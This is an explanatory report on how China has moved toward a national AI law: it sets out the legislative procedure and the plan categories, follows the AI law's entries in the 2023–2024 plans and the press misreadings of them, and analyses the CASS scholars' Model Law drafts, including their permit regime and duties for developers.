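# Earlier steps toward a Chinese AI law, and what the May 2026 commitment changes

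## How does a law get onto the agenda in China?

As of the end of 2026, China still has no single national law on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward drafting one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). In 2024 it again included a "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" in its yearly legislative plan, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

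The State Council had listed the bill as "preparatory", a status that carries no commitment to a date. Understanding such an entry requires knowing who makes laws in China and how the official plans work.

### Who drafts, who reviews and who decides

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets once a year. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC) meets about every two months and passes most laws. Under the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), which governs lawmaking, the full Congress makes the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The NPCSC makes the rest and can also amend the basic laws between the yearly sessions.

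Several bodies may send a bill to the NPCSC, including the Supreme People's Court, the Central Military Commission, the NPC's special committees and any ten NPCSC members. The State Council accounts for the largest share. It is responsible, alone or jointly, for 48 of the 79 top-priority projects in the NPCSC's plan for its current five-year term, as translated by NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature. It submitted 60 bills between 2021 and 2025, according to a Ministry of Justice briefing reported in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026).

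Such a bill starts in a ministry. The Ministry of Public Security, for instance, drafts the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, and the central bank drafts a new Financial Law with three financial regulators. The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular containing its 2025 legislative plan, requires the drafting ministry to consult every department whose duties the bill touches. If the bill creates permits, requires spending, grants tax breaks or changes which department does what, the ministry also needs the consent of the authorities in charge of those matters. A bill on a subject that many ministries share therefore needs many agreements before it leaves the government.

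The draft then goes to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews it on the State Council's behalf. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) describes this review as a further round of revision. The ministry checks the draft against Party decisions, the Constitution and existing law, may ask the public for comments, and can shelve the draft or send it back. These procedures are for the State Council's own regulations, but they also apply to preparing bills, as far as they fit. Once the ministry considers the text ready, it sends it to the State Council's leaders for approval. Under the 2025 plan, the ministry can also bring together people from several bodies and organise the drafting itself if a project is major, urgent and very important to the Party leadership.

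The Legislation Law also allows an NPC special committee or the NPCSC's working body, instead of a ministry, to organise the drafting of a law that is "comprehensive" or "fundamental", or that affects the overall picture. This route matters for a law on AI as a whole. For specialised subjects, the drafters may invite outside experts or hand the drafting to a research institution.

The Communist Party leadership has authority over all of these bodies. The NPCSC's five-year plan needs the approval of the Party's central leadership. According to the State Council's 2025 circular, the Party's Central Committee had agreed to the State Council's plan for that year, and Table.Media's *State Council* (2026) reported that the government and the Party had both approved the 2026 plan. The NPCSC's annual plan formally needs only the vote of the Council of Chairpersons, the NPCSC's leading officers, but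 it commits the legislature to report major legislative matters to the Party leadership and ask for instructions.

### Laws, regulations and rules

Chinese law distinguishes three kinds of national instrument, which differ in who makes them and what they can do. English speakers tend to call all of China's binding texts on technology "laws".

| | Law | Administrative regulation | Ministry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
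| Maker | NPC or NPCSC | State Council, by an order that the Premier signs | A ministry, or another central body with administrative powers |
| Rank | Above both of the others | Below laws, above ministry rules | Below both of the others |
| Crimes, and penalties that restrict personal freedom | Yes | No | No |
| New duties for citizens and companies | Yes | Yes, within the State Council's constitutional powers | Only with a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order |
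| Reach across government | All agencies | All ministries | The issuing ministry's own field |

The last two rows explain much of the case for a national law on any new technology. Ministry rules all have the same rank, so one ministry cannot use a rule to settle a question that falls partly under another's authority. For such questions, the Legislation Law requires the ministries to issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. If two ministries' rules conflict, the State Council decides which applies.

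An administrative regulation can go much further, and for many purposes it can serve in place of a law. The NPC or NPCSC may also authorise the State Council to regulate some matters that otherwise need a law, normally for no more than five years. That authorisation cannot cover crimes, detention or the judicial system, so the legislature would have to create any new criminal offence specific to AI.

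### The plans, and a bill's place in them

The State Council and the NPCSC each publish a legislative plan every year. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both 2026 plans came out on 11 May. The State Council's plan covers what the government will prepare, including its own administrative regulations. The Ministry of Justice compiles that plan from the ministries' proposals. The NPCSC's plan covers what the legislature will deliberate. The Legislation Law requires the State Council to coordinate its plan with the NPCSC's.

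The NPCSC's five-year plan, which currently runs to 2028, sits above both. It sorts projects into three categories. Category I bills have "relatively ripe" conditions, and their sponsors plan to submit them within the term. Category II holds 51 bills to work on now and submit once conditions allow. Category III lists subjects that need more research before anyone settles on a bill.

A project can appear in the annual plans at one of five levels, from the weakest commitment to the strongest. The 2026 numbers come from the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) and from the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's plan for the year.

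1. Mentioned in the text only. A sentence names a subject for legislation, with no bill title and no ministry in charge.
2. Preparatory bill (预备提请). The bill has a title, but the State Council does not promise to send it to the legislature that year and names no drafter. There were 28 of these in 2026.
3. Bill for submission (拟提请). The State Council intends to send the bill to the NPCSC that year and names the body that drafts it. There were 14.
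4. Scheduled for first reading. The NPCSC has put the bill on its own list for the year. There were 19.
5. Under deliberation. The NPCSC has already begun work on the bill. There were 15, of which the legislature had passed three by the time it published the plan.

The two plans do not fit together neatly. The NPCSC's plan also has a preparatory list, which ends with subjects that have no bill title, including AI. NPC Observer (2024) calls the titled entries "backup projects", meaning bills that will most likely pass one day but are unlikely to come up that year. The same bill can also have a different status in each plan. In 2026 the State Council's plan listed the amendment of the Lawyers Law as a bill for submission, while the NPCSC's listed it as only preparatory. The NPCSC still reviewed it in August.

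Even professionals misread these entries. In April 2024, the law firm Akin Gump told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* that the State Council would submit the draft AI law to the NPCSC that year. The State Council had not committed to doing so, because the AI law was a preparatory bill.

Readers also need to check both plans before concluding that the government has dropped a bill. The State Council's 2025 plan listed the Trademark Law revision as a bill for submission, but its 2026 plan left it out. China IP Law Update first called the omission noteworthy, then added a correction saying that the bill was in the NPCSC's plan. The State Council no longer listed the bill because it had moved on to deliberation.

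The Telecommunications Law shows how long a bill can stay on the second step. In *Telecom law not yet in sight*, a China Daily article, Li (2007) reported that the law had been in drafting for more than 20 years. The responsible ministry had sent what it considered a final version to the State Council in 2004, and the NPCSC had made the law a top priority in 2006. An official who had worked on the draft saw only "a slim chance" that it would pass in 2007.

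Almost two decades later, the law is first in Category II of the five-year plan. It was also the first preparatory bill on the State Council's list in both 2025 and 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) and its 2026 successor both list it among their preparatory projects. The bill has had a title, a responsible body, at least one complete draft and a period as a priority, but it has still not become law.

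In the meantime, the State Council's *Telecommunications Regulations of China (2016)*, an administrative regulation of 80 articles, has governed the telecoms industry. It dates from September 2000, and the State Council has amended it twice. With a workable regulation in force, the government can leave the harder disagreements over a law unsettled for a long time. The telecoms case is extreme, though, and doesn't show what normally happens to a preparatory bill.

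### Three readings

Once a bill is on the agenda of an NPCSC meeting, the procedure is fairly predictable. The Legislation Law provides for deliberation at three meetings, called readings, before a vote. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in groups. At the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee presents a revised draft and reports on the changes and the main open issues. At the third, the committee reports on the results of the deliberation and presents another revised draft. A bill passes with a majority of all NPCSC members, not just of those present, and the President then signs it.

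After a reading, the NPCSC normally publishes the draft and takes public comments for at least 30 days, though the Council of Chairpersons can decide not to publish it. This is often when outsiders first see an official text.

A bill can pass after only two readings if the parties involved broadly agree. It can pass after one in an emergency, or if the parties agree and the bill is narrow or only amends an existing law. The law against cross-border corruption passed after two readings in 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that it had its first reading in August, and People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the NPCSC adopted it at its next session on 6 November.

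A bill can also fail at this stage. The Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation if disagreement over whether the law is necessary or workable has held it up for two years. This gives the government a reason to settle its internal disagreements before submitting a bill, which can also keep a contested bill in the preparatory category for years.

### How binding the plans are

Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, described the current five-year plan as the basis for the term's work but also as "aspirational and guiding in nature", open to adjustment as needs change. He said that Category III projects, and even projects outside the plan, could be added to an annual plan or go straight to review once conditions were ripe. NPC Observer, which translated these remarks, places the five-year plans between binding and advisory, but closer to binding. The plans have no legal force, but that seems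 a fair reading of the practice. Past legislatures took up most Category I projects but only about a quarter of those in Category II.

The State Council's annual plans are not binding either. In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice proposed to make them more reliable by changing the procedures for administrative regulations. Under the proposal, a regulation could enter the plan only if the responsible ministry had submitted a full draft and no major disagreement over it remained. The State Council had scheduled this revision of the procedures for completion in 2025, but the 2026 plan lists it only as a preparatory item.

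Projects can also reach the agenda without being in a plan, because each plan has a clause that allows additions. The State Council's clause covers any other project that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. The NPCSC's annual clause covers laws needed to carry out Party decisions in fields such as reform, defence and national security. The NPCSC does add bills this way. Its 2026 plan does not include the revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, but NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) lists the bill on the agenda of the April session, and the bill had its second reading in August.

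A subject can move quickly even if it has a low place in the NPCSC's plan and no bill title. The 2026 plan listed the control of online abuse alongside AI, in the same sentence and with the same status. Less than three months after the plan came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a complete draft law on cyberbullying, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The bill still had to reach the NPCSC.

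The five-year plan has a similar clause at the end of Category I, which lists the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" among other fields. NPC Observer interprets this as giving AI legislation the same priority as any titled Category I project, but not guaranteeing that the NPCSC will consider an AI law before the term ends in 2028.

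## How did an AI law enter the official plans between 2017 and 2024?

The phrase "healthy development of artificial intelligence" is older than the five-year plan that lists it. The State Council used it in July 2017 in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, its strategy for making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Most of that document concerns research, industry and talent. One passage calls for a framework of laws, regulations and ethics to safeguard AI's healthy development, and the plan's timetable has a legal target for each of three dates:

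- By 2020, initial ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some fields (部分领域的人工智能伦理规范和政策法规初步建立).
- By 2025, an initial system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies (初步建立人工智能法律法规、伦理规范和政策体系).
- By 2030, a more complete version of the same system (建成更加完善的人工智能法律法规、伦理规范和政策体系).

None of these targets requires a single AI law. The term 法律法规 covers both laws and regulations, so provisions spread across many texts could meet the targets. The State Council also asked for research on narrower questions, such as civil and criminal liability for AI applications, and for early safety rules on self-driving cars and service robots.

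China more or less met the 2020 target, which was modest. Three ministries issued trial rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2018, and a government expert committee published principles for AI governance in 2019. The 2025 target is harder to judge. By then regulators had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and in October 2025 the NPCSC added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Those could generously be called an initial system, but most of the detailed duties are in ministry rules, and laws add little.

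In 2018, the NPCSC placed AI in Category III, the lowest category in its five-year legislative plan. According to NPC Observer, the last two legislatures reviewed only a few projects from Category III or from outside their plans.

Four more entries followed in 2023 and 2024. The last column uses the five levels of commitment in the annual plans, where they apply.

| Date | Plan | Chinese wording | Translation | Place |
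|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NPCSC, five-year | 人工智能 | Artificial intelligence | Category III, no bill title |
| 6 June 2023 | State Council, annual | 预备提请……人工智能法草案 | Prepare to submit … the draft Artificial Intelligence Law | Level 2, preparatory bill |
| 7 September 2023 | NPCSC, five-year | 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展 | Advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of AI | Closing paragraph of Category I, no bill title |
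| 8 May 2024 | NPCSC, annual | 研究……人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目 | Research legislative projects on … the healthy development of AI | Level 1, text only, at the end of the preparatory list |
| 9 May 2024 | State Council, annual | 预备提请……人工智能法草案 | Prepare to submit … the draft Artificial Intelligence Law | Level 2, preparatory bill |

### June 2023: a bill with a title

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan was its first to name an AI bill. The State Council's attached project list, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), begins with 17 numbered bills for submission, each with its drafter in brackets. The Energy Law, for example, is assigned to the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration. One long sentence below these bills lists 34 preparatory bills without drafters. The draft AI law is the 25th of the 34, between a Radio and Television Law and a Pharmacists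 Law.

In *Mode Selection and System Expansion of China's Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Hu and Hong (2024) argued that because AI legislation was now in the State Council's plan, research should turn from whether to legislate to how. They proposed a basic AI law, with separate branch laws for promoting the industry and for technical standards. In *人工智能法*, a symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), the journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now favoured legislation but still disagreed considerably about its aims, structure and rules.

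### How the press got the date wrong

Several news outlets read the June entry as a commitment for that year. Two days after the plan came out, the state-run Global Times reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that a draft "will be submitted" to the NPCSC for review in 2023. In the South China Morning Post, Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, described the submission of a draft AI law as one of more than 50 measures up for review. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the NPCSC but said there was no specific timeline.

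The State Council's list does not support the 2023 date, because the AI law was not among the 17 bills the government planned to send to the NPCSC that year. Feng's figure of 51 suggests how the mistake arose, since it is the sum of the 17 bills for submission and the 34 preparatory bills. The two groups are easy to mix up in Chinese because the phrases that introduce them, 拟提请全国人大常委会审议 ("plan to submit to the NPCSC for deliberation") and 预备提请全国人大常委会审议 ("prepare to submit to the NPCSC for deliberation"), differ only in their opening characters.

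Other outlets reported the plan accurately. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that China was "considering drafting" a law and that the plan included preparing a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of digital regulation, likewise described the government as preparing a draft for submission. The government's English summary also gave reason to doubt the more excited reports. China's State Council (2023) mentioned the 17 draft laws there and gave food security, infectious diseases and cultural relics as examples, but did not mention AI.

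The legislature released its 2023 agenda on 29 May, eight days before the State Council's plan, as NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) reported.

Even a place among the 17 would not have guaranteed a review in 2023. Seven of them had still not had a first reading when the National People's Congress Standing Committee drew up its plan for the following year, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024). The plan scheduled six of the seven for a first reading in 2024, including the Energy Law and the Atomic Energy Law, and put the other, the Social Assistance Law, on its preparatory list.

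### September 2023: priority without a title

Three months after the State Council named an AI law, the NPCSC published its five-year plan without that title. Of the 34 preparatory bills on the State Council's June list, only the AI law is missing from the plan. The other 33 appear in the bilingual text that NPC Observer published, a few of them under a changed name or attached to a related bill.

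The clause at the end of Category I mentions the healthy development of AI instead. Under it, the NPCSC will schedule a matter "at the appropriate time" (适时) when Party policy in the listed fields requires the legislature to make, amend, repeal or interpret a law, or to adopt a decision.

Still, NPC Observer counts AI among five subjects that moved up from Category III of the 2018 plan. Of the other four, only territorial planning reached Category I, and it received a bill title. The 2018 plan also had a clause with similar language, and NPC Observer credits that earlier language with a fair number of the defence and national security bills that the previous legislature passed.

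The NPCSC kept broad discretion, however. It named no drafter and set no date within the term. Nor did it commit to a single law on AI, since the wording would also cover an amendment to an existing law, such as the article it added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The same plan lists a Digital Economy Promotion Law, with a responsible committee, in the lower-priority Category II. The NPCSC was therefore willing to name a technology bill before conditions for it were ripe, but chose not to name one for AI.

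The plan gives no reason for that choice. The NPCSC may have wanted to keep the form of AI legislation open, or it may have considered the State Council's bill too undeveloped to list. Both could be true, and what officials said in 2024 fits both explanations.

### May 2024: two plans, a day apart

The NPCSC released its 2024 plan on 8 May. The plan scheduled 39 bills for review, 16 already under deliberation and 23 for a first reading, and none was an AI law. AI appears after the preparatory projects with titles, in a list of research subjects that also includes the fiscal and tax system and internet governance (网络治理). Both of those were Category III subjects in the five-year plan, so the NPCSC was now grouping AI with matters it had judged unready for a bill.

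The 2024 plan also omits innovation and AI from its clause on unlisted legislation, though the five-year plan's clause had included them. The new clause lists reform, defence, national security and foreign-related law, but ends with "etc." (等), so the NPCSC could still have used it for AI. Still, the wording suggests that the NPCSC did not expect to review an AI bill that year. It asked "the relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting on all the preparatory projects, with review to follow "depending on the circumstances" (视情安排审议).

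The State Council's plan came out the next day and, as Geopolitechs reported, again listed the draft AI law as preparatory. The official English summary, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (State Council, 2024), mentions 21 draft laws for submission and 30 administrative regulations but once more leaves out AI.

Going a year without advancing is not unusual for a preparatory bill, but seven of the 34 preparatory bills from June 2023 were on the NPCSC's list for a first reading in 2024. They were a new law on hazardous chemicals and changes to the laws on unfair competition, accounting, statistics, civil aviation, prisons and urban residents' committees. Changing an existing law is easier than writing the first law on a subject that many ministries share.

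### Did the government have a draft?

Both State Council plans refer to a "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案), but the title is poor evidence that a text existed. All 34 preparatory bills in the 2023 plan have the word "draft" (草案) in their names, whatever stage they had reached. Akin Gump, the law firm that also misread the 2024 timetable, told clients that the draft was "not available to the public", as if there were a text to release.

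Committee reports that the NPC Standing Committee approved in October 2023, in response to bills proposed by NPC deputies, show how far those stages could differ. The industry ministry had set up a working group for the Telecommunications Law and completed a draft. The finance ministry had sent its revision of the Accounting Law to the State Council in August 2021, and the Ministry of Justice was reviewing it. The Ministry of Justice was still studying the main problems for a revision of the Prisons Law to solve, and the responsible NPC committee wanted a draft "as soon as possible". Yet the State Council had listed a "draft revision" of that law four months earlier.

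It is also unclear who was responsible for drafting an AI law. The State Council's listing implies that a ministry was, but Geopolitechs named the NPCSC as the drafter. The Ministry of Science and Technology answered at least one formal question about the law's progress, which suggests it had some role, but not necessarily as lead drafter.

Officials' public remarks in 2024 were mostly about research and principles. Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a client note on one of the academic drafts, mentions that an official said early that year that the government was researching ethics and safety in fields such as AI. The firm considered the timeline for a law uncertain because the legal issues were complex. In August the science ministry replied to a proposal from one of China's minor political parties on promoting the generative AI industry. According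 to MLex's *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (2024), the reply described AI legislation as advancing in an orderly manner, which gives little indication of how far the work had progressed.

Wang Hongyu explained the planned law at a conference on internet law in Beijing in July 2024. Wang headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the staff body that works on the NPCSC's bills. Geopolitechs, which attended and published an account of the speech, considered it the fullest official explanation of the law up to that point.

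Wang argued that AI carried real risks but that there was no need to exaggerate them, and that failing to develop was the greatest source of insecurity. Wang cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 as a warning. The act required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and critics blame it for holding back the British car industry. Wang also often raised competition between major powers, and warned against copying other countries' legislation.

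The speech proposed legislating in phases, starting by applying existing rules flexibly through legal or judicial interpretation, for instance to decide whether developers may train large models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could be authorised to make rules for particular uses, such as connected vehicles. Amendments or "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) laws, meaning short laws on a single problem, would deal with urgent problems that were holding back the industry. A general AI law would cover only basic issues common to the whole field and would have to fit with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

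Most of this programme could go ahead without a general AI law, which helps explain why the NPCSC kept its own entries so open-ended. Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, and so far it has not enacted one.

None of these statements shows that the government had a complete draft by the end of 2024. A ministry may have had a working text, since Chinese ministries often circulate drafts internally long before they publish anything. But a finished bill close to submission seems unlikely, because the official language changed little afterwards. In March 2026, nearly three years after the bill first entered the State Council's plan, Justice Minister He Rong was still promising to accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

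## What did the first academic draft, the CASS Model Law, propose?

The government has not published a draft AI law, but a team of scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a research institution under the State Council, published a complete one ten weeks after the State Council first named the bill. Version 1.0 of this Model Law came out on 16 August 2023, according to Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)”*. Its 73 articles are available in English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI arranged.

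### Who wrote it, and with what standing

Zhou Hui, deputy director of CASS's research office for cyber and information law, led the drafting team. The draft came out of a CASS research project on how China reviews AI ethics and regulates AI. Its full title includes the label "expert suggestion draft" (专家建议稿), which means it is a scholars' proposal with no official status. In an accompanying explanation, the drafters described it as a reference for legislative work and said they expected to revise it, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of specialist comments.

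Drafts like this sometimes feed into official bills and sometimes lead nowhere. The DigiChina forum gives the example of China's data protection law. A government office asked a CASS team to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

The drafting team has some access to lawmakers. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation. The drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company.

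### Scope and definitions

Article 2 of version 1.0 covers the research, development, provision and use of AI in China. It also covers activity abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national security, public interests or the rights of its people and organisations. Foreign companies engaged in such activity would need an office or a representative in China (Article 41).

Article 71 defines AI as automated systems that operate with some autonomy, serve particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment, for instance through predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a credit-scoring program or a shopping app's recommendation system. Version 1.0 has no exemption for scientific research, private use or the armed forces.

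The draft distinguishes between developers, providers and users of AI. Developers design algorithms, label data, and train and test models. Providers offer AI commercially, or to the public even if they don't charge for it. Almost all the duties fall on developers and providers.

The definition of a developer is flawed because the Chinese text limits it to those who do only (仅) development work. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it would be a provider, not a developer, and would escape the special duties for developers of large models. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, because it would exempt most of the companies those duties are aimed at.

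### A national AI office

Article 12 would create a National AI Office (国家人工智能办公室) responsible for both the development and the management of AI. Provinces and major cities would have their own AI authorities. The national office would write rules, organise technical standards, monitor risks, prepare for emergencies, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). It would also issue permits and impose fines.

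The Model Law did not specify where in the government this office would sit. Existing regulators would keep their powers and, under Article 12, cooperate with the new office within their own responsibilities.

### The negative list and the permit

The main regulatory tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services. Those on the list need a permit, and all others need only a filing, meaning registration with a regulator (Article 23). Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, correctly noted in the DigiChina forum that the draft has no list of prohibited uses. The name "negative list" can suggest otherwise, and Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the same forum, described the listed items as "off-limits" even though the draft allows them with a permit.

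The Model Law leaves the list to the National AI Office, which would lead the drafting, publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73) and update it periodically. The office would have to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses nearly the same test to classify data. The test suits data better than AI because it focuses on attacks and misuse. It does not clearly cover harm that an AI system causes through its own errors or while working as intended.

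For anything on the list, the procedure has six steps:

1. **Timing.** The company needs the permit before it starts to develop the product, and not just before release (Article 24).
2. **Eligibility.** The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, and the person in charge must be a Chinese citizen. It needs specialist staff for quality, safety, human oversight and compliance, working systems for data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds (Article 25).
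3. **Application.** The company submits proof of all this, along with a security assessment report, a catalogue of technical documents and a summary of its safety logs (Article 26).
4. **First check.** The office has 10 working days to check the application. It can ask for corrections, and treats the application as withdrawn if the company fails to make them without a proper reason (Article 27).
5. **Decision.** The office decides within 45 days of accepting the application and can extend this by 10 days. It must give written reasons for a refusal (Article 27).
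6. **After approval.** The permit has a fixed duration and scope. The company must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk (Article 29).

The first and third steps do not fit together well. A company may not begin development without a permit, but to get one it must submit a security assessment and logs, which it would normally produce during development. Article 26 may have been meant to require only plans and test designs, but it does not distinguish these from a completed assessment and logs.

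### Duties of developers and providers

Articles 33 to 40 set general duties for developers and providers. Both must test for security before release, fix defects, respond to incidents, guard against harmful bias, manage risks and carry out ethics reviews. Providers must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and label synthetic content. If a product greatly affects someone's rights, the user can demand an explanation of how it reaches decisions.

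Providers must audit their products at least every two years (Article 46) and keep automatic logs (Article 47). Those on the negative list must also make sure that humans can intervene or take over at any time (Article 50).

Developers would have to help providers meet many of these duties, for example by sharing risk assessments. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, considered this division of responsibility a major improvement on China's 2023 generative AI rules, which treated both groups as service providers. A developer could no longer use a contract or a claim of business secrecy to leave all the responsibility with the company that sells the product.

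Article 43 adds duties for developers of "foundation models", a term the draft does not define. It usually means large models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt for many tasks. These developers must:

- manage risks to national security, the public, individuals and the economic order;
- set up systems for managing their models and data;
- write fair rules for companies that build on the model, and not abuse a dominant market position;
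- help those companies meet their own legal duties;
- cut off companies that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a yearly social responsibility report.

Much of this closely follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which sets duties for large internet platforms. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI argued in the DigiChina forum that the provisions on foundation models and human control showed some convergence between Chinese and international experts on the risks of the most advanced AI. The human-control provisions support his claim better than Article 43, which contains no test for dangerous capabilities and half of whose duties concern a developer's dealings with other companies.

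### Support for industry and open source

Chapter 2, on promoting AI, provides for public computing resources, shared data, university programmes, investment funds and pilot projects in government agencies. It says these agencies should give priority to buying safe and reliable AI. Most of these articles only state that the government "supports" or "encourages" something, with no amounts or deadlines.

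Companies would probably gain more from the enforcement provisions. The office would set up a regulatory sandbox where companies could test products under supervision with reduced liability (Article 56). It would also publish a list of minor violations that carry no penalty (Article 55). A company that broke the law could avoid administrative punishment if its compliance programme passed an evaluation, and prosecutors could be lenient in criminal cases (Article 69).

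The CASS Model Law encourages open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, but doesn't reduce their duties. Article 16 supports open-source platforms and communities, but the law defines a provider as anyone who offers AI to the public, even for free. A volunteer who released a small model would therefore have to file it and audit it every two years.

### Liability and penalties

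If an AI product violated someone's personal rights and caused damage, a developer or provider that had failed in its duties under the law would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault (Article 66). This would reverse the usual burden of proof. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could sue on behalf of large groups of people (Article 67).

For most breaches, the office could order corrections, confiscate illegal gains and suspend a service (Article 61). A company that refused to make corrections would face a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, the maximum would rise to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and each responsible manager could face a fine of up to RMB 1 million. The Personal Information Protection Law structures its penalties the same way, but its maximum is 5% of revenue instead of 4%. Developing or offering listed AI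 without a permit would carry a separate fine of up to 4% of revenue and an order to stop (Article 63).

The penalty chapter contains some wrong cross-references. Article 63 cites Article 32 as the source of the permit requirement, but that requirement is in Article 24, and Article 32 is about answering questions from the public. Article 61 sets penalties for breaching Articles 34 to 51, but the company duties are in Articles 33 to 50. Read literally, Article 61 imposes no fine on a company that skips the security tests in Article 33, yet it covers Article 51, which only lists the office's own tasks.

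### An example: releasing a large general-purpose model

Version 1.0 does not settle whether a Chinese company would need a permit to release a large general-purpose model to the public, because that depends on a negative list that has not been written. Such a model would be an obvious candidate for the list, given its economic importance and potential for misuse. But Article 43 regulates foundation models without putting them on the list, so the drafters may have expected that many would need only a filing.

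| | If the model is on the list | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Permit | Filing |
| Authority | National AI Office | The responsible AI authority |
| When | Before development starts | Within 10 working days after launch |
| Official time limit | 45 days from acceptance, or 55 with an extension | 30 working days once the documents are complete |
| Possible refusal | Yes, with written reasons | The authority can only ask for missing documents |
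| Maximum company fine for skipping this step | RMB 400 million | RMB 1 million for refusing to correct the breach, or RMB 400 million in a serious case |

If the model is on the list and the company has already trained it, the company has broken the law before applying for a permit. Frequent updates could also be a problem, because each update that changed the model's risk would need a new permit, and the office could take up to 55 days to decide.

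After a refusal, the company may not develop or offer the model. The draft sets no waiting period before a new application. It has no clause on appeals, but China's general administrative law would let the company request a review of the refusal or sue over it.

If the model could affect national security, the company must pass a security review in addition to getting any required permit, whether or not the model is on the list. The review decision is final (Article 52).

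If the company gets its permit and then has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, the office can suspend the permit and set a deadline for corrections. It can revoke the permit if the company misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty after the suspension (Article 28).

### What changed in later versions

The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023. It dealt with safety and the division of responsibilities, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024, a month after a separate group of law schools published its own draft. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that CASS and the Internet Society of China presented version 2.0 at a conference with Tsinghua and other universities.

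According to its summary, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list and the division between developers and providers. The biggest change for ordinary companies was in who had to file. Version 1.0 required every provider outside the negative list to do so, while version 2.0 required it only of providers above a certain number of users. In an essay for the 2024 symposium by Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui explained this change as a way to reduce the cost of reviews and permits while controlling the main risks.

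According to Zhou Hui's essay, the team chose a negative list over a system with several risk levels because AI changes quickly. The drafters worried that unclear levels would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs.

Version 2.0 offered more help to developers. It proposed tax credits for spending on AI safety, and special AI zones where cities would have more freedom to set their own rules. Zhou Hui also called for new copyright rules on training data that would let developers use some works without permission if they paid for them, and others without permission or payment.

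The aim was to secure a supply of data. In the same symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that most Chinese developers trained their large models on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright limited access to high-quality Chinese material.

The team presented version 3.0 at a China Law Society forum on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a description by Zhou, Cao and colleagues that accompanied the multilingual edition that June, names 30 drafters. New elements included protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and ethics reviews throughout an AI system's life.

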